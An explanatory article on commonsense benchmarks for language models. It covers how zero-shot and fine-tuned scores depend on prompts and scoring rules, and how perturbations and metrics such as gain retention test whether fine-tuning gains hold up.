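# Zero-shot and fine-tuned language models on commonsense tasks, and whether the gains from fine-tuning survive perturbed inputs

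## Commonsense tests, fine-tuning and perturbation

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This also enables it to answer questions, and researchers have long used questions about everyday life to find out how much a model has learned about objects, events and people. These tests, called commonsense tasks, usually consist of multiple-choice questions that adults find trivial. Researchers can test a model without further training, or they can first fine-tune it, which means training it on thousands of solved questions of the same kind. The fine-tuned model usually scores higher.

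Fine-tuning may have produced that higher score by improving the model's grasp of everyday situations, or its ability to apply what it had already learned. It may also have taught the model patterns specific to one test, such as how the wrong answers tended to be phrased. One way to find out is to alter the questions slightly and measure how much of the advantage remains. A model without fine-tuning needs to be tested on the same altered questions, because if its score drops just as much, fine-tuning is not what made the fine-tuned model brittle.

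### Five tests of common sense

Winograd schemas are the oldest of the tests that matter most here. They are named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who used the original example in his 1972 thesis, and Hector Levesque proposed them in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, gives the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The model has to decide whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, and every schema is a pair of sentences like this. Guessing gets 50% right because there are two options.

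The sentences are paired to defeat tricks such as "pick the noun nearest the pronoun", which gives the same answer for both sentences and so must be wrong for one of them. Levesque and his co-authors also excluded sentences in which the changed word reveals the answer on its own. For example, a sentence in which a racecar overtakes a school bus because "it" was going so fast is a bad item, since racecars and speed go together in ordinary text. Replacing the racecar with a delivery truck makes the item acceptable.

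Good schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis wrote about three an hour, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), and the standard collection has only 273 sentences. Its creators did not want a training set because they saw no point in training a program specifically on schemas. Other researchers later paid crowd workers to write a much larger set, WinoGrande, which has about 40,000 training examples but often breaks the original rules.

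The other four tests were released with training sets. In HellaSwag, the model reads a short description and picks the most plausible of four continuations, so random guessing would score about 25%. One item describes a bearded man who talks to a camera and pulls faces. In the right ending he holds up a razor and starts to shave, while in the wrong ones he eats on a ladder, scrubs a floor or wipes someone else's face. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) took the descriptions and right endings from video captions and how-to articles. They generated the wrong endings with a language model and kept those that other models had trouble telling from real ones, a method they call adversarial filtering.

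PIQA tests physical knowledge. Each item has a goal and two possible solutions, so random guessing again scores 50%. In one item, the goal is to make an outdoor pillow, and the options are to blow into a tin can or into a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band. Crowd workers wrote both the correct solution and a similar but wrong one, called the "trick", and the two differ by only a word or two in roughly 60% of items (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019).

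Social IQA tests commonsense reasoning about people. In one example, Alex has spilled the food she just cooked all over the floor, and the model must choose what she will want to do next: taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess. With three options, chance accuracy is 33.3%. To get wrong answers that sound plausible, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *SocialIQA*, asked workers a different question about the same scene, such as what Alex did beforehand, and used the correct replies as wrong options for the original question.

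CommonsenseQA has five answer options per question, so chance accuracy is 20%. One question is where on a river a person could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day, and the options are a waterfall, a bridge, a valley, a pebble and a mountain. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, started from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. They showed workers one concept ("river") and three others linked to it in the same way, and the workers wrote a question for each of the three. The right answer to each question is therefore a wrong option in the other two, and each question also has two additional wrong options.

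| Test | What the model reads | Options | Chance | Human accuracy | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | A sentence with an ambiguous pronoun | 2 | 50% | about 95% | 273 |
| HellaSwag | The start of a scene or how-to text | 4 | 25% | 95.6% | 70,000 |
| PIQA | A practical goal | 2 | 50% | 94.9% | about 21,000 |
| Social IQA | A social situation and a question | 3 | 33.3% | 84.4% | 37,588 |
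| CommonsenseQA | A question | 5 | 20% | 88.9% | 12,247 |

A raw score means little without the chance level. A score of 60% is three times the chance rate on CommonsenseQA but not far above chance on PIQA. Human accuracy also matters. People miss about one in six questions on Social IQA, so a model that scores 85% has little room for meaningful improvement.

### Pretraining, instruction tuning and fine-tuning

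A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in sources such as web pages and books, which need no human labeling. In doing so, it picks up a good deal of everyday knowledge, because information about which objects go inside others helps it complete a sentence about trophies and suitcases.

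Instruction tuning came later and trains a model on many different tasks at once, each phrased as a request. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, wrote ten request templates for each of 62 existing datasets and trained a model called FLAN on the resulting mixture. They hoped it would learn to follow instructions in general, including for tasks not in the mixture.

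From here on, fine-tuning means only training a model on labelled examples of a single task, such as the 16,000 training questions of PIQA. This training adjusts the model's weights to make the labelled answers more probable. (Some methods, such as LoRA, freeze the original weights and train small added matrices instead.) Instruction tuning is technically fine-tuning too, and Wei and colleagues call it that in their title, but it has a different purpose. An instruction-tuned model still counts as untuned for PIQA if it never trained on PIQA's training set.

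Solved examples can also go into the prompt, the text the model receives when it is tested. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made the distinctions most researchers now use. It defines fine-tuning as updating the model's weights on a dataset for the task. In few-shot evaluation, the prompt contains a few solved examples and the weights don't change. In zero-shot evaluation, the model gets only a description of the task.

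### The changing meaning of "zero-shot"

A year earlier, "zero-shot" had a looser meaning. Zellers and colleagues used it for HellaSwag questions about activities missing from the training set, such as sharpening knives. The model that answered them would now be called fine-tuned, because it had already trained on tens of thousands of other HellaSwag questions.

Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if no dataset of the same type had appeared in instruction tuning. To test FLAN on common sense, they removed every commonsense dataset from the tuning mixture, along with a group of reading tests that also required common sense. They had to train a separate model for each type of task they wanted to test this way.

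Few current models could meet that standard, because practice questions now enter training much earlier. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes how developers add question-and-answer and instruction data in a stage between pretraining and the final tuning, partly to prepare models for later tasks. For example, the mid-training data for the open model OLMo 2 included 17 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of FLAN instruction data, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) records, and the developers removed items that belonged to evaluation benchmarks. This keeps the model from memorising those answers, but the model can still practise on other questions of much the same type.

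Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that training on the test task is not malpractice and should not be confused with leaking the test questions. But they say it spoils comparisons, because more task-relevant data in pretraining can make one family of models look better than another. *Task Contamination* (2023) raises a related doubt about few-shot and zero-shot results. The study searched training data for examples of test tasks and counted those that included both the input and the answer.

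Four-way multiple-choice questions were fairly unusual text for an untuned model in 2019, but the pretraining data of a 2026 model probably includes many of them. The newer model has therefore learned part of what fine-tuning once had to teach before fine-tuning starts, so gains measured on old and new models don't represent quite the same quantity.

In 2016, at the only competition ever held for Winograd schemas, the best of six systems got 58% on a set of related pronoun problems. By the end of 2019, fine-tuned pretrained models had passed 90% on the schemas themselves. *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?* (Kejriwal and Shen, 2020) reports that in August 2020 the top scores on the public leaderboards were 93.9% for HellaSwag, 90.1% for PIQA and 83.2% for Social IQA, and that many of the leading systems were fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a model from 2019. GPT-3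 had appeared that May, and its developers had deliberately not fine-tuned it. Its Winograd results were impressive for a model that saw at most a few dozen examples, although *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that some of the questions had been in its training text. Models then grew, instruction tuning became routine, and large models reached high scores on these tests without being fine-tuned for them.

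### Shortcuts

In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the Winograd challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". After programs had beaten the test, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, a group that included two of the test's creators, conceded the point and concluded that solving schemas is no substitute for commonsense reasoning.

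A program can do well on such a test by using shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in a dataset without requiring the knowledge or reasoning the test is meant to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails when the cow is on a beach. The paper compares the classifier to a student who learns a chapter by rote and gets a good grade in a multiple-choice exam.

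Even the hand-written Winograd schemas contain shortcuts. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. In ordinary text, repairs are associated with roofs rather than trees, so word association is enough to work out what "it" refers to. Later researchers identified 37 of the 273 sentences as solvable this way.

An ordinary test set will not expose the problem, because researchers usually split one pool of questions at random into a training part and a test part, so any quirk of the question writers turns up in both. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of stars and moons. The stars always appear in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons, which are smaller, appear in the other two corners. A program could sort the pictures by shape, size or position. All three rules work perfectly on new pictures from the same source,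 so distinguishing them requires pictures in which shape, size and position no longer go together.

Models can learn shortcuts in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning. Ordinary text often links roofs with repairs, for example, so a model can learn that association before it is fine-tuned. A model is much more likely to learn the quirks of one dataset, such as a slightly odd style in machine-written endings, from fine-tuning on that dataset.

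### Five kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a controlled change to a test item. Most perturbations in the literature fall into five kinds, shown here on the trophy sentence.

| Change | Example | Correct answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering or relabelling the options | Put the suitcase first, or label the options 1 and 2 in place of A and B | Still the trophy |
| Deleting part of the input | Keep only "because it is too large" | Impossible to work out |
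| Rewording | "The trophy would not go into the brown suitcase, as it was too large" | Still the trophy |
| A small edit that changes the answer | Replace "large" with "small" | The suitcase |
| A change of dataset | Fine-tune on Winograd-style sentences, then test on PIQA | Depends on the new question |

Deletion differs from the other perturbations because it removes the information that common sense would need. Elazar and colleagues cut schemas down to fragments that no person could resolve. A model that still beats chance over a large number of these fragments must be relying on some regularity other than the situation the full sentence describes.

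Reordering and rewording are easy to apply to thousands of questions, and they catch a model that depends on the position of an option or on an exact phrase. But they miss shortcuts based on word associations. A model that links roofs with repairs will still answer correctly after any change of tense or sentence structure that keeps both words. Edits that reverse the answer test for this shortcut better, because they keep nearly all the words but make the old answer wrong. They also take more work, because someone has to check that each new sentence is natural and its answer clear.

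Changing the dataset is the least precise of the five because it changes the number of options, the layout, the writing style and the subject all at once. Kejriwal and Shen reasonably argue that a model with general common sense should lose little performance when it moves from one commonsense test to another. But a model fine-tuned on Social IQA was trained on questions about motives and feelings, while PIQA is about physical objects such as trash bags and rubber bands. Some of its losses on PIQA may come from unfamiliar material rather than shortcuts.

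## How zero-shot and fine-tuned scores are produced

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text. To make it answer a multiple-choice question, researchers write a prompt and choose a rule that converts the probabilities into one of the options. Together, these choices can change an untuned model's score by tens of points, even though they have nothing to do with common sense. Fine-tuning adapts the model to one particular prompt and rule, so the gap between the zero-shot and fine-tuned scores depends partly on how poorly they suited the untuned model.

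### Writing the prompt

Some tests are easy to turn into text. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, Sood and Savelka (2026) paste each of HellaSwag's four endings after the description. They fill the blank in a WinoGrande sentence with each name in turn. In one item, Sarah was a much better surgeon than Maria, so one of them always got the easier cases, and the model has to compare the version with Sarah to the version with Maria. For PIQA, they put "Question:" before the goal and "Answer:" before each solution.

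Social IQA is more awkward because its questions don't read like ordinary prose. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021) got better results by rewriting the questions as statements. In one item, Tracy takes Jesse's students on a field trip and pays for everyone, and the question is how you would describe Tracy. The rewritten prompt ends with "Tracy is", so "selfish" or "very generous" can complete the sentence.

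In the other common format, the prompt labels each option with a letter and the model answers with a letter. The model therefore has all the options in its input when it answers.

### Choosing an answer

The oldest scoring rule uses the likelihood of each option's text. The program adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the option's tokens:

S(y) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

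Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the option. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so the best option is the one with the sum closest to zero. Every extra token pushes the sum further down, which puts long options at a disadvantage. A common remedy is to divide by the number of tokens:

M(y) = S(y) / n

The two versions can disagree, for example on the Social IQA item in which Alex has spilled her food and the model must choose what she will want to do next. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

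| Option | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| taste the food | 0.01, 0.3, 0.2 | −7.42 | −2.47 |
| mop up | 0.05, 0.4 | −3.91 | −1.96 |
| run around in the mess | 0.02, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.7 | −6.39 | −1.28 |

The sum gives the correct answer, "mop up", but the average gives "run around in the mess", because the words after its unlikely first word are easy to predict. Hoffmann and colleagues found the same bias on PIQA, Social IQA and WinoGrande, where the average tended to favour longer answers. The sum often favours shorter ones.

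On some tests the choice makes a huge difference. Sood and Savelka trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model family, on correct HellaSwag endings and then scored it in several ways. It got 61.7% with the sum, 78.1% with the average per token and 80.2% with an average per character. (Parameters are the individual weights, and their number is the usual measure of a model's size.)

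A second rule uses the option letters. The prompt contains the question and all its options, and the program compares the probabilities the model gives to "A", "B" and so on as the next token. The length of the options no longer matters, but the model has to connect each letter with the text beside it. The order of the options can also affect the result, which can't happen when the program scores each option's text separately, without the others in the prompt.

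Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), cited by Sood and Savelka, found that accuracy could shift by up to 11% depending on whether the space after "Answer:" was tokenized together with the letter or separately.

Under the third rule, the model writes freely and a program then searches its text for an answer. This is closest to how people use chatbots, and it lets the model reason in writing before it answers. It also works for models whose developers don't reveal probabilities. Its weakness is that the search may count a correct answer as wrong if it appears in an unexpected form.

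### Gopher and the answer-only baseline

Hoffmann and colleagues tested how much of a zero-shot score reflects common sense. They used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind that was among the largest of its day. Their most useful check was an answer-only baseline, which scores each option without giving the model the question. If the options contained no clues to the correct answer, accuracy would be at chance.

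The last column below gives the best fine-tuned scores of the time. They come from *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021), which trained an 11-billion-parameter model on six commonsense datasets together and then, in most cases, on each test separately.

| Test | Chance | Gopher, answers only | Gopher, zero-shot | UNICORN, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 93.9% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% | 86.6% |
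| Social IQA | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 83.2% |
| PIQA | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 90.1% |

On PIQA, Gopher beat chance by about 30 points, and it could get 23 of those without seeing the goal. On HellaSwag, it beat chance by 54 points and could get 32 of those from the answers alone. The smallest model in the family, with 44 million parameters, got only 25.8% on HellaSwag from the answers alone. Zero-shot accuracy therefore rose with size partly because larger models were better at guessing without the question.

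Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the answer-only scores to surface cues and quirks of the datasets. This probably understates the model's knowledge in some cases. For example, blowing into a tin can and tying it with a rubber band is strange whatever the goal, and recognising that takes some everyday knowledge. But a model that sees only the answers isn't matching a solution to a goal, which is the skill PIQA is meant to test. A fine-tuned model can use the same clues and can learn more of them from thousands of training examples.

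The same study varied the scoring rule, the prompt format and the span of text that the program scored. These choices moved zero-shot accuracy by up to 19 points. The true range may be wider, because the researchers changed only one choice at a time. The scoring rule mattered most overall, and the largest swings were on HellaSwag and PIQA. On Social IQA, rewriting the questions as statements had the largest effect.

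Differences in evaluation settings can make added knowledge look more useful than it is. Earlier researchers reported that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, got 41.2% on Social IQA zero-shot and 47.5% with the help of a commonsense knowledge base. Hoffmann and colleagues got 46.7% from GPT-2 without a knowledge base, just by choosing better evaluation settings. When they added knowledge bases to their own models, accuracy barely improved and sometimes fell.

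Solved examples in the prompt helped most where the task format was least natural. With 64 examples, Gopher gained 7.3 points on Social IQA but only 1.0 on PIQA and 0.2 on HellaSwag.

The study also extrapolated from its six model sizes to estimate that human-level scores on three of the four tests would need at least 100 trillion parameters. That estimate now looks unreliable. Qwen3-8B is 35 times smaller than Gopher, yet it scored 86.5% on PIQA without task training when Sood and Savelka tested it using the letter rule. The extrapolation assumed that only model size would change, but developers have since changed the training data too, partly by adding practice questions.

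### The wording of instructions

Testing an instruction-tuned model also requires choosing how to word the instruction. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write instructions for tasks from two general benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-bench Lite. The paper compares these 319 instructions with wordings used in the models' instruction tuning.

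All five models tested did worse overall with the new instruction wordings. The loss ranged from 2.2 points for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 to 5.6 points for Alpaca-7B, whose accuracy at sorting texts into several categories fell from 32.1% to 16.4%. In another test, Flan-T5 did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar instruction for the right one. Larger versions of Flan-T5 were no less sensitive to wording than smaller ones.

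Neither benchmark tests commonsense, and the effect is probably smaller on ones that do. The larger Flan-T5 lost only half a point on MMLU, which consists of ordinary four-option questions. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the students' instructions for such questions and the familiar ones. PIQA and Social IQA questions can use much the same wording, though an unusual task description is more likely to lower the score.

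### When a low score is a format failure

On PIQA, which tests knowledge of physical objects, the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) gets 51.5% when it has to name a letter, which is barely above chance. It gets 67.4% when the program compares the likelihoods of the two solutions. Some of those extra points may come from clues in the answers alone, as they did for Gopher, but the letter score still clearly understates what the model can do.

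At 8 billion parameters the order reverses, so no single scoring rule treats every model fairly. Qwen3-8B gets 86.5% on PIQA with letters and 76.3% with text likelihood. On HellaSwag it gets 80.1% with letters and 55.2% with text likelihood. Both likelihood scores use the sum, which does badly on HellaSwag.

Free generation can fail more severely. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ZO-Act*, asked Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, to generate answers to eight tests and checked them by matching the text. The untuned model averaged 21.2%, while random guessing would give about 35%. It scored 2.2% on Social IQA and 0.0% on WinoGrande. Ignorance can't explain the zero, because WinoGrande has two options and guessing would get about half the questions right. The model probably hardly ever wrote its answer in a form that the program accepted.

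LOZO, one of the training methods in the same comparison, raised the WinoGrande score by more than 50 points, to 50.6%. The model had learned to produce valid answers, but it was correct only about as often as random guessing would be.

A zero-shot score therefore needs at least two checks, a comparison with chance and a recalculation under a second scoring rule, before anyone treats it as a measure of knowledge.

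### What fine-tuning optimises

Fine-tuning usually minimises a quantity called cross-entropy loss. If the model has to name a letter, the loss on one question is

L = −log p(c | x)

where x is the prompt with all its options and c is the correct letter. A model that gives the correct letter a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. After each batch of questions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

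The alternative is a classification head, a small component that replaces the part of the model that predicts words. The program feeds in each option separately, together with the question. For option k the network produces a list of numbers h(k), and the head multiplies them by a list of learned weights w to get a single score, z(k) = w · h(k). For K options, of which c is correct, the loss is

L = −log( exp z(c) / [exp z(1) + exp z(2) + … + exp z(K)] )

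Training raises the score of the correct option relative to the others. The head that produces these scores has only 1,024 weights in the smallest Qwen3 model. Earlier fine-tuned models such as RoBERTa generally used such a head, while current chat models are more often trained to output the option's letter or a short answer.

Sood and Savelka compared the two methods on the same models and data. For the smallest model, the head was 2 to 3 points better on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA. At 8 billion parameters, the differences were not statistically significant.

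A third method, which trained the model only on correct continuations, did much worse. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 66.8% on HellaSwag this way, against 90.8% with the head. Sood and Savelka conclude that a model needs to see wrong options to learn to rank them below right ones. That is reasonable, but a model that saw wrong options may also have learned to recognise the machine-written style of HellaSwag's wrong endings.

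Fine-tuned models' scores also depend heavily on whether testing uses the same scoring rule as training. Qwen3-8B, trained to answer by letter, got 89.3% on WinoGrande when tested the same way. When the program scored the same model on the same questions by text likelihood, most of the gain disappeared, and accuracy fell to 69.9%, only about 4 points above the untuned model's likelihood score. The two likelihood scores handled length differently, but that matters little on WinoGrande.

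Sood and Savelka take such drops as evidence that the wrong rule underestimates what a model has learned. They may be right, since letter training adjusts only what the model predicts at the answer position. But if fine-tuning had broadly improved the model's ability to judge which situations are plausible, sensible sentences should also have become more likely, and they became only slightly more likely.

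### LoRA

An 8-billion-parameter model is expensive to fine-tune in full, so most recent studies use LoRA. A model's weights sit in large matrices, or grids of numbers. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025), W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B. BA starts at zero, so the model begins exactly as it was before fine-tuning.

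Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the rank is 16. W contains 16,777,216 weights. B and A contain 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, less than 1% as many as W. After training, the program can add BA to W, so the fine-tuned model runs as fast as the original.

A higher rank doesn't always help. In *LESS IS MORE*, Tian, Wei and colleagues (2025) report that LLaMA3-8B averaged 80.8% on eight tests with rank 16, 83.3% with rank 32 and 82.7% with rank 64. Training time rose from 8 hours to more than 30.

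LoRA restricts how the weights can change, but it can still change a model's answers substantially. It took the smallest Qwen3 model from chance to 78.5% on HellaSwag with letters. It can also leave a model badly overconfident. Cong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on a small part of WinoGrande and got 70.3% accuracy, but the model's probabilities were off by 28.8 points on average. Those numbers are consistent with a model that assigns a probability close to 1 to nearly every answer, including the 30% that are wrong. Cross-entropy encourages this, because the loss keeps falling as the probability of an already correct training answer rises towards 1.

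### Commonsense-170K

Many LoRA studies train on the same mix, Commonsense-170K. It comes from *LLM-Adapters* (2023), which put eight existing datasets into a common format of a task description followed by the question and the answer. *DT-LoRA* (2026) lists the dataset sizes.

| Dataset | Training examples | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 63,200 | 1,267 |
| HellaSwag | 39,900 | 10,042 |
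| Social IQA | 33,400 | 1,954 |
| PIQA | 16,100 | 1,838 |
| BoolQ | 9,400 | 3,270 |
| OpenBookQA | 5,000 | 500 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,300 | 2,376 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,100 | 1,172 |

A model trains once on the whole mix and takes each of the eight tests, and its overall score is the average of the eight results. That average is a loose measure of common sense. The two ARC sets contain school science questions, and OpenBookQA combines elementary science with everyday knowledge. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) describes BoolQ as yes-or-no questions about a passage that contains the necessary information. Each test counts equally, so these four sets make up half the average, although they supply only about a tenth of the training examples.

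The mix also contains many duplicates. *SaMA* (2026) removed them and had 147,000 examples left. The duplicates probably come from WinoGrande, whose largest training set has 40,398 questions. The mix has 63,200 WinoGrande questions, and the difference of nearly 23,000 is almost exactly the number of duplicates. Models trained on the standard mix have therefore probably seen some WinoGrande questions more than once.

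Because the tests come from the same eight sources, the average is weak evidence of how a model would do on questions from other sources. Studies also differ in scoring. Dong and colleagues match generated text, while *LoSiA* (2025) picks the option with the highest likelihood, on the grounds that this is less sensitive to phrasing.

### The size of the gap

The most informative comparisons test the same model before and after fine-tuning. *Selective State-Space Adaptation and Retrieval for Language Model Reasoning* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) makes this comparison for three open models, fine-tuned with rank-16 LoRA and 10,000 training examples. The scores are averages over the eight tests listed above.

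| Model | Untuned | Fine-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.1% | 88.3% | 11.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.6% | 80.6% | 13.0 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.7% | 86.6% | 17.9 points |

Dokme and Heck's untuned Llama score is much higher than the 21.2% that Dong and colleagues measured for Llama-3-8B, a closely related model. A typical fine-tuned score is about 81%, so fine-tuning seems to add 60 points to Dong and colleagues' score but 13 to Dokme and Heck's. The 13-point gain is a much more believable estimate of what fine-tuning does beyond fixing the format, although it may still include some format learning.

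Averages also hide large differences between tests. The next table uses Sood and Savelka's results for letter training. It subtracts the better of the two zero-shot scores from the fine-tuned score, so that one bad scoring rule doesn't inflate the gain.

| Model and test | Zero-shot, letter | Zero-shot, text | Fine-tuned, letter | Gain over the better zero-shot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, HellaSwag | 25.6% | 36.3% | 78.5% | 42.2 points |
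| Qwen3-0.6B, WinoGrande | 49.6% | 56.0% | 67.8% | 11.8 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B, PIQA | 51.5% | 67.4% | 74.7% | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B, HellaSwag | 80.1% | 55.2% | 95.5% | 15.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B, WinoGrande | 61.0% | 65.4% | 89.3% | 23.8 points |
| Qwen3-8B, PIQA | 86.5% | 76.3% | 92.1% | 5.6 points |

On HellaSwag and PIQA, the gain from fine-tuning shrinks as the model grows, mainly because the larger model does much better without it. On WinoGrande, the gain grows with model size. From the smallest model to the 8-billion-parameter one, the better untuned score rises by about 9 points, while the fine-tuned score rises by more than 20. It isn't clear why. Sood and Savelka switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, so the gap might narrow if untuned models could use it.

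For comparison, UNICORN's lead over zero-shot Gopher in 2021 was 14.8 points on HellaSwag, 15.5 on WinoGrande and 9.6 on PIQA. These are different models, one 25 times larger than the other, so the figures don't support a precise trend, but they do suggest that some gap remains. An open model of moderate size still gains a lot from fine-tuning on some commonsense tests and fairly little on others.

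Fine-tuned scores also vary from paper to paper. *Echo-LoRA* (2026) and Tian and colleagues both use a baseline of 80.8%, the average for LLaMA3-8B fine-tuned with LoRA on Commonsense-170K. *Direction or Magnitude?* (2026) reports 87.4% for the same model and training mix, also with ordinary LoRA. In *POME* (2025), standard training with the Adam optimiser gives 84.8%. Training settings alone can evidently shift the result by 6 or 7 points. The new method in *Echo-LoRA* beats the 80.8% baseline by 6.7 points, which is about the score plain LoRA reached in *Direction or Magnitude?*.

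All these matched pairs come from open models, because researchers need the weights to fine-tune a model and read its probabilities freely. Sood and Savelka also compare their results with published scores for larger models. Their fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model beats GPT-3 and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on HellaSwag and PIQA, though neither of those had trained on the tasks. A high zero-shot score from the strongest commercial models would be hard to interpret, because outsiders usually can't tell whether the models' training data already included the training sets of these tests.

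## Measuring whether a gain survives perturbation

Researchers measure how much a perturbation hurts performance in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Most of these measures describe one model at a time, which isn't enough to show the effect of fine-tuning.

### Drops, flips and groups

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop. If A is a model's accuracy on the original items and A′ is its accuracy on the perturbed ones, then

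accuracy drop = A − A′

relative drop = (A − A′) / A

A fall from 80% to 60% is an accuracy drop of 20 points and a relative drop of 25%.

Both figures compare totals, which can hide a lot of movement. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and someone then reorders the options. If ten right answers become wrong and ten wrong ones become right, the drop is zero, although at least 20 answers have changed. The flip rate catches this:

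flip rate = questions on which the answer changes / all questions

But the flip rate doesn't measure whether the answers are correct, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a flip rate of zero.

Accuracy and stability under perturbation don't always improve together. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options of questions from MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and counted a question as flipped unless the model chose the same option in every rotation. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 59.1% and a flip rate of 54.7%. When they told it to reason before answering, accuracy rose by 6.5 points, but the flip rate barely changed. They also hid the options, let the model answer in its own words, and matched its text to the most similar option. The order of the options can't affect this method, so its flip rate is zero by design, but accuracy fell considerably.

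For sets of closely related items, such as the two sentences of a Winograd schema, there is the group score, which Elazar and colleagues proposed. If s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a group with m items earns

min(s₁, s₂, …, sₘ)

and the group score is the average over all groups. A group therefore earns a point only if the model gets every item in it right.

A model that always picks the trophy, whether "it" is too large or too small, gets one sentence in every pair right, so it scores 50% on single sentences and 0% on pairs. A model that guesses at random also scores 50% on single sentences, but 25% on pairs. A model that gets both sentences right in half the pairs and both wrong in the rest scores 50% on both measures. A model with 75% accuracy on single sentences could have solved anything from 50% to 75% of the pairs.

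The flip rate would be useless here because the right answer changes between the two sentences. The model that always picks the trophy has a flip rate of zero, but it gets one of the two sentences wrong.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, use a measure that separates hard questions from unstable ones. For each question, they take the share p of its versions that the model answers correctly. Then

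brittleness = average of p(1 − p) / [average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across questions]

A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the numerator of the brittleness score. A question that it gets right in half the versions adds the most. For some models, the score was as high as one half. Because the score is a share of the variation rather than an amount, a model that makes very few mistakes could have a high score and still lose hardly any accuracy.

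### The four measurements

To measure the effect of fine-tuning, researchers need to test both the untuned and the fine-tuned model on the original and the perturbed items, which gives four accuracies. The numbers below are invented.

| | Original items | Perturbed items | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| Fine-tuned model | 85% | 65% | 20 points |
| Gain from fine-tuning | 30 points | 15 points | |

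Write U and F for the original accuracies of the untuned and fine-tuned models, and U′ and F′ for their perturbed accuracies. Then

gain retention = (F′ − U′) / (F − U) = 15 / 30 = 50%

The fine-tuned model drops four times as far as the untuned one, yet half of its advantage survives. Someone choosing a model for questions like the perturbed ones should still choose the fine-tuned model. The same formula can be rearranged:

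gain retention = 1 − (drop of fine-tuned model − drop of untuned model) / original gain

So some of the gain is lost only if the fine-tuned model drops by more points than the untuned one.

Many perturbation experiments test only fine-tuned models. Suppose one of them reports a fall from 85% to 65% on a test with five options. Each of these untuned models, also invented, is compatible with that result:

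| Untuned model | Gain on perturbed items | Gain retention |
|---|---|---|
| 55% to 55% | 10 points | 33% |
| 55% to 50% | 15 points | 50% |
| 55% to 35% | 30 points | 100% |

In the last row, both models lost 20 points under perturbation, perhaps because the model was already brittle before fine-tuning or because the questions became harder. Testing only the fine-tuned model can't distinguish the three cases.

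Gain retention can be high even when a model has not become better at choosing the right answer. LOZO's gain on WinoGrande apparently came entirely from the ability to write readable answers. That ability would probably survive most rewording, so retention would be close to 100% even though the model was only guessing. Retention is also unreliable when the original gain is small. Qwen3-8B gained 5.6 points on PIQA, so an error of one point in the perturbed gain would shift its retention by about 18 percentage points.

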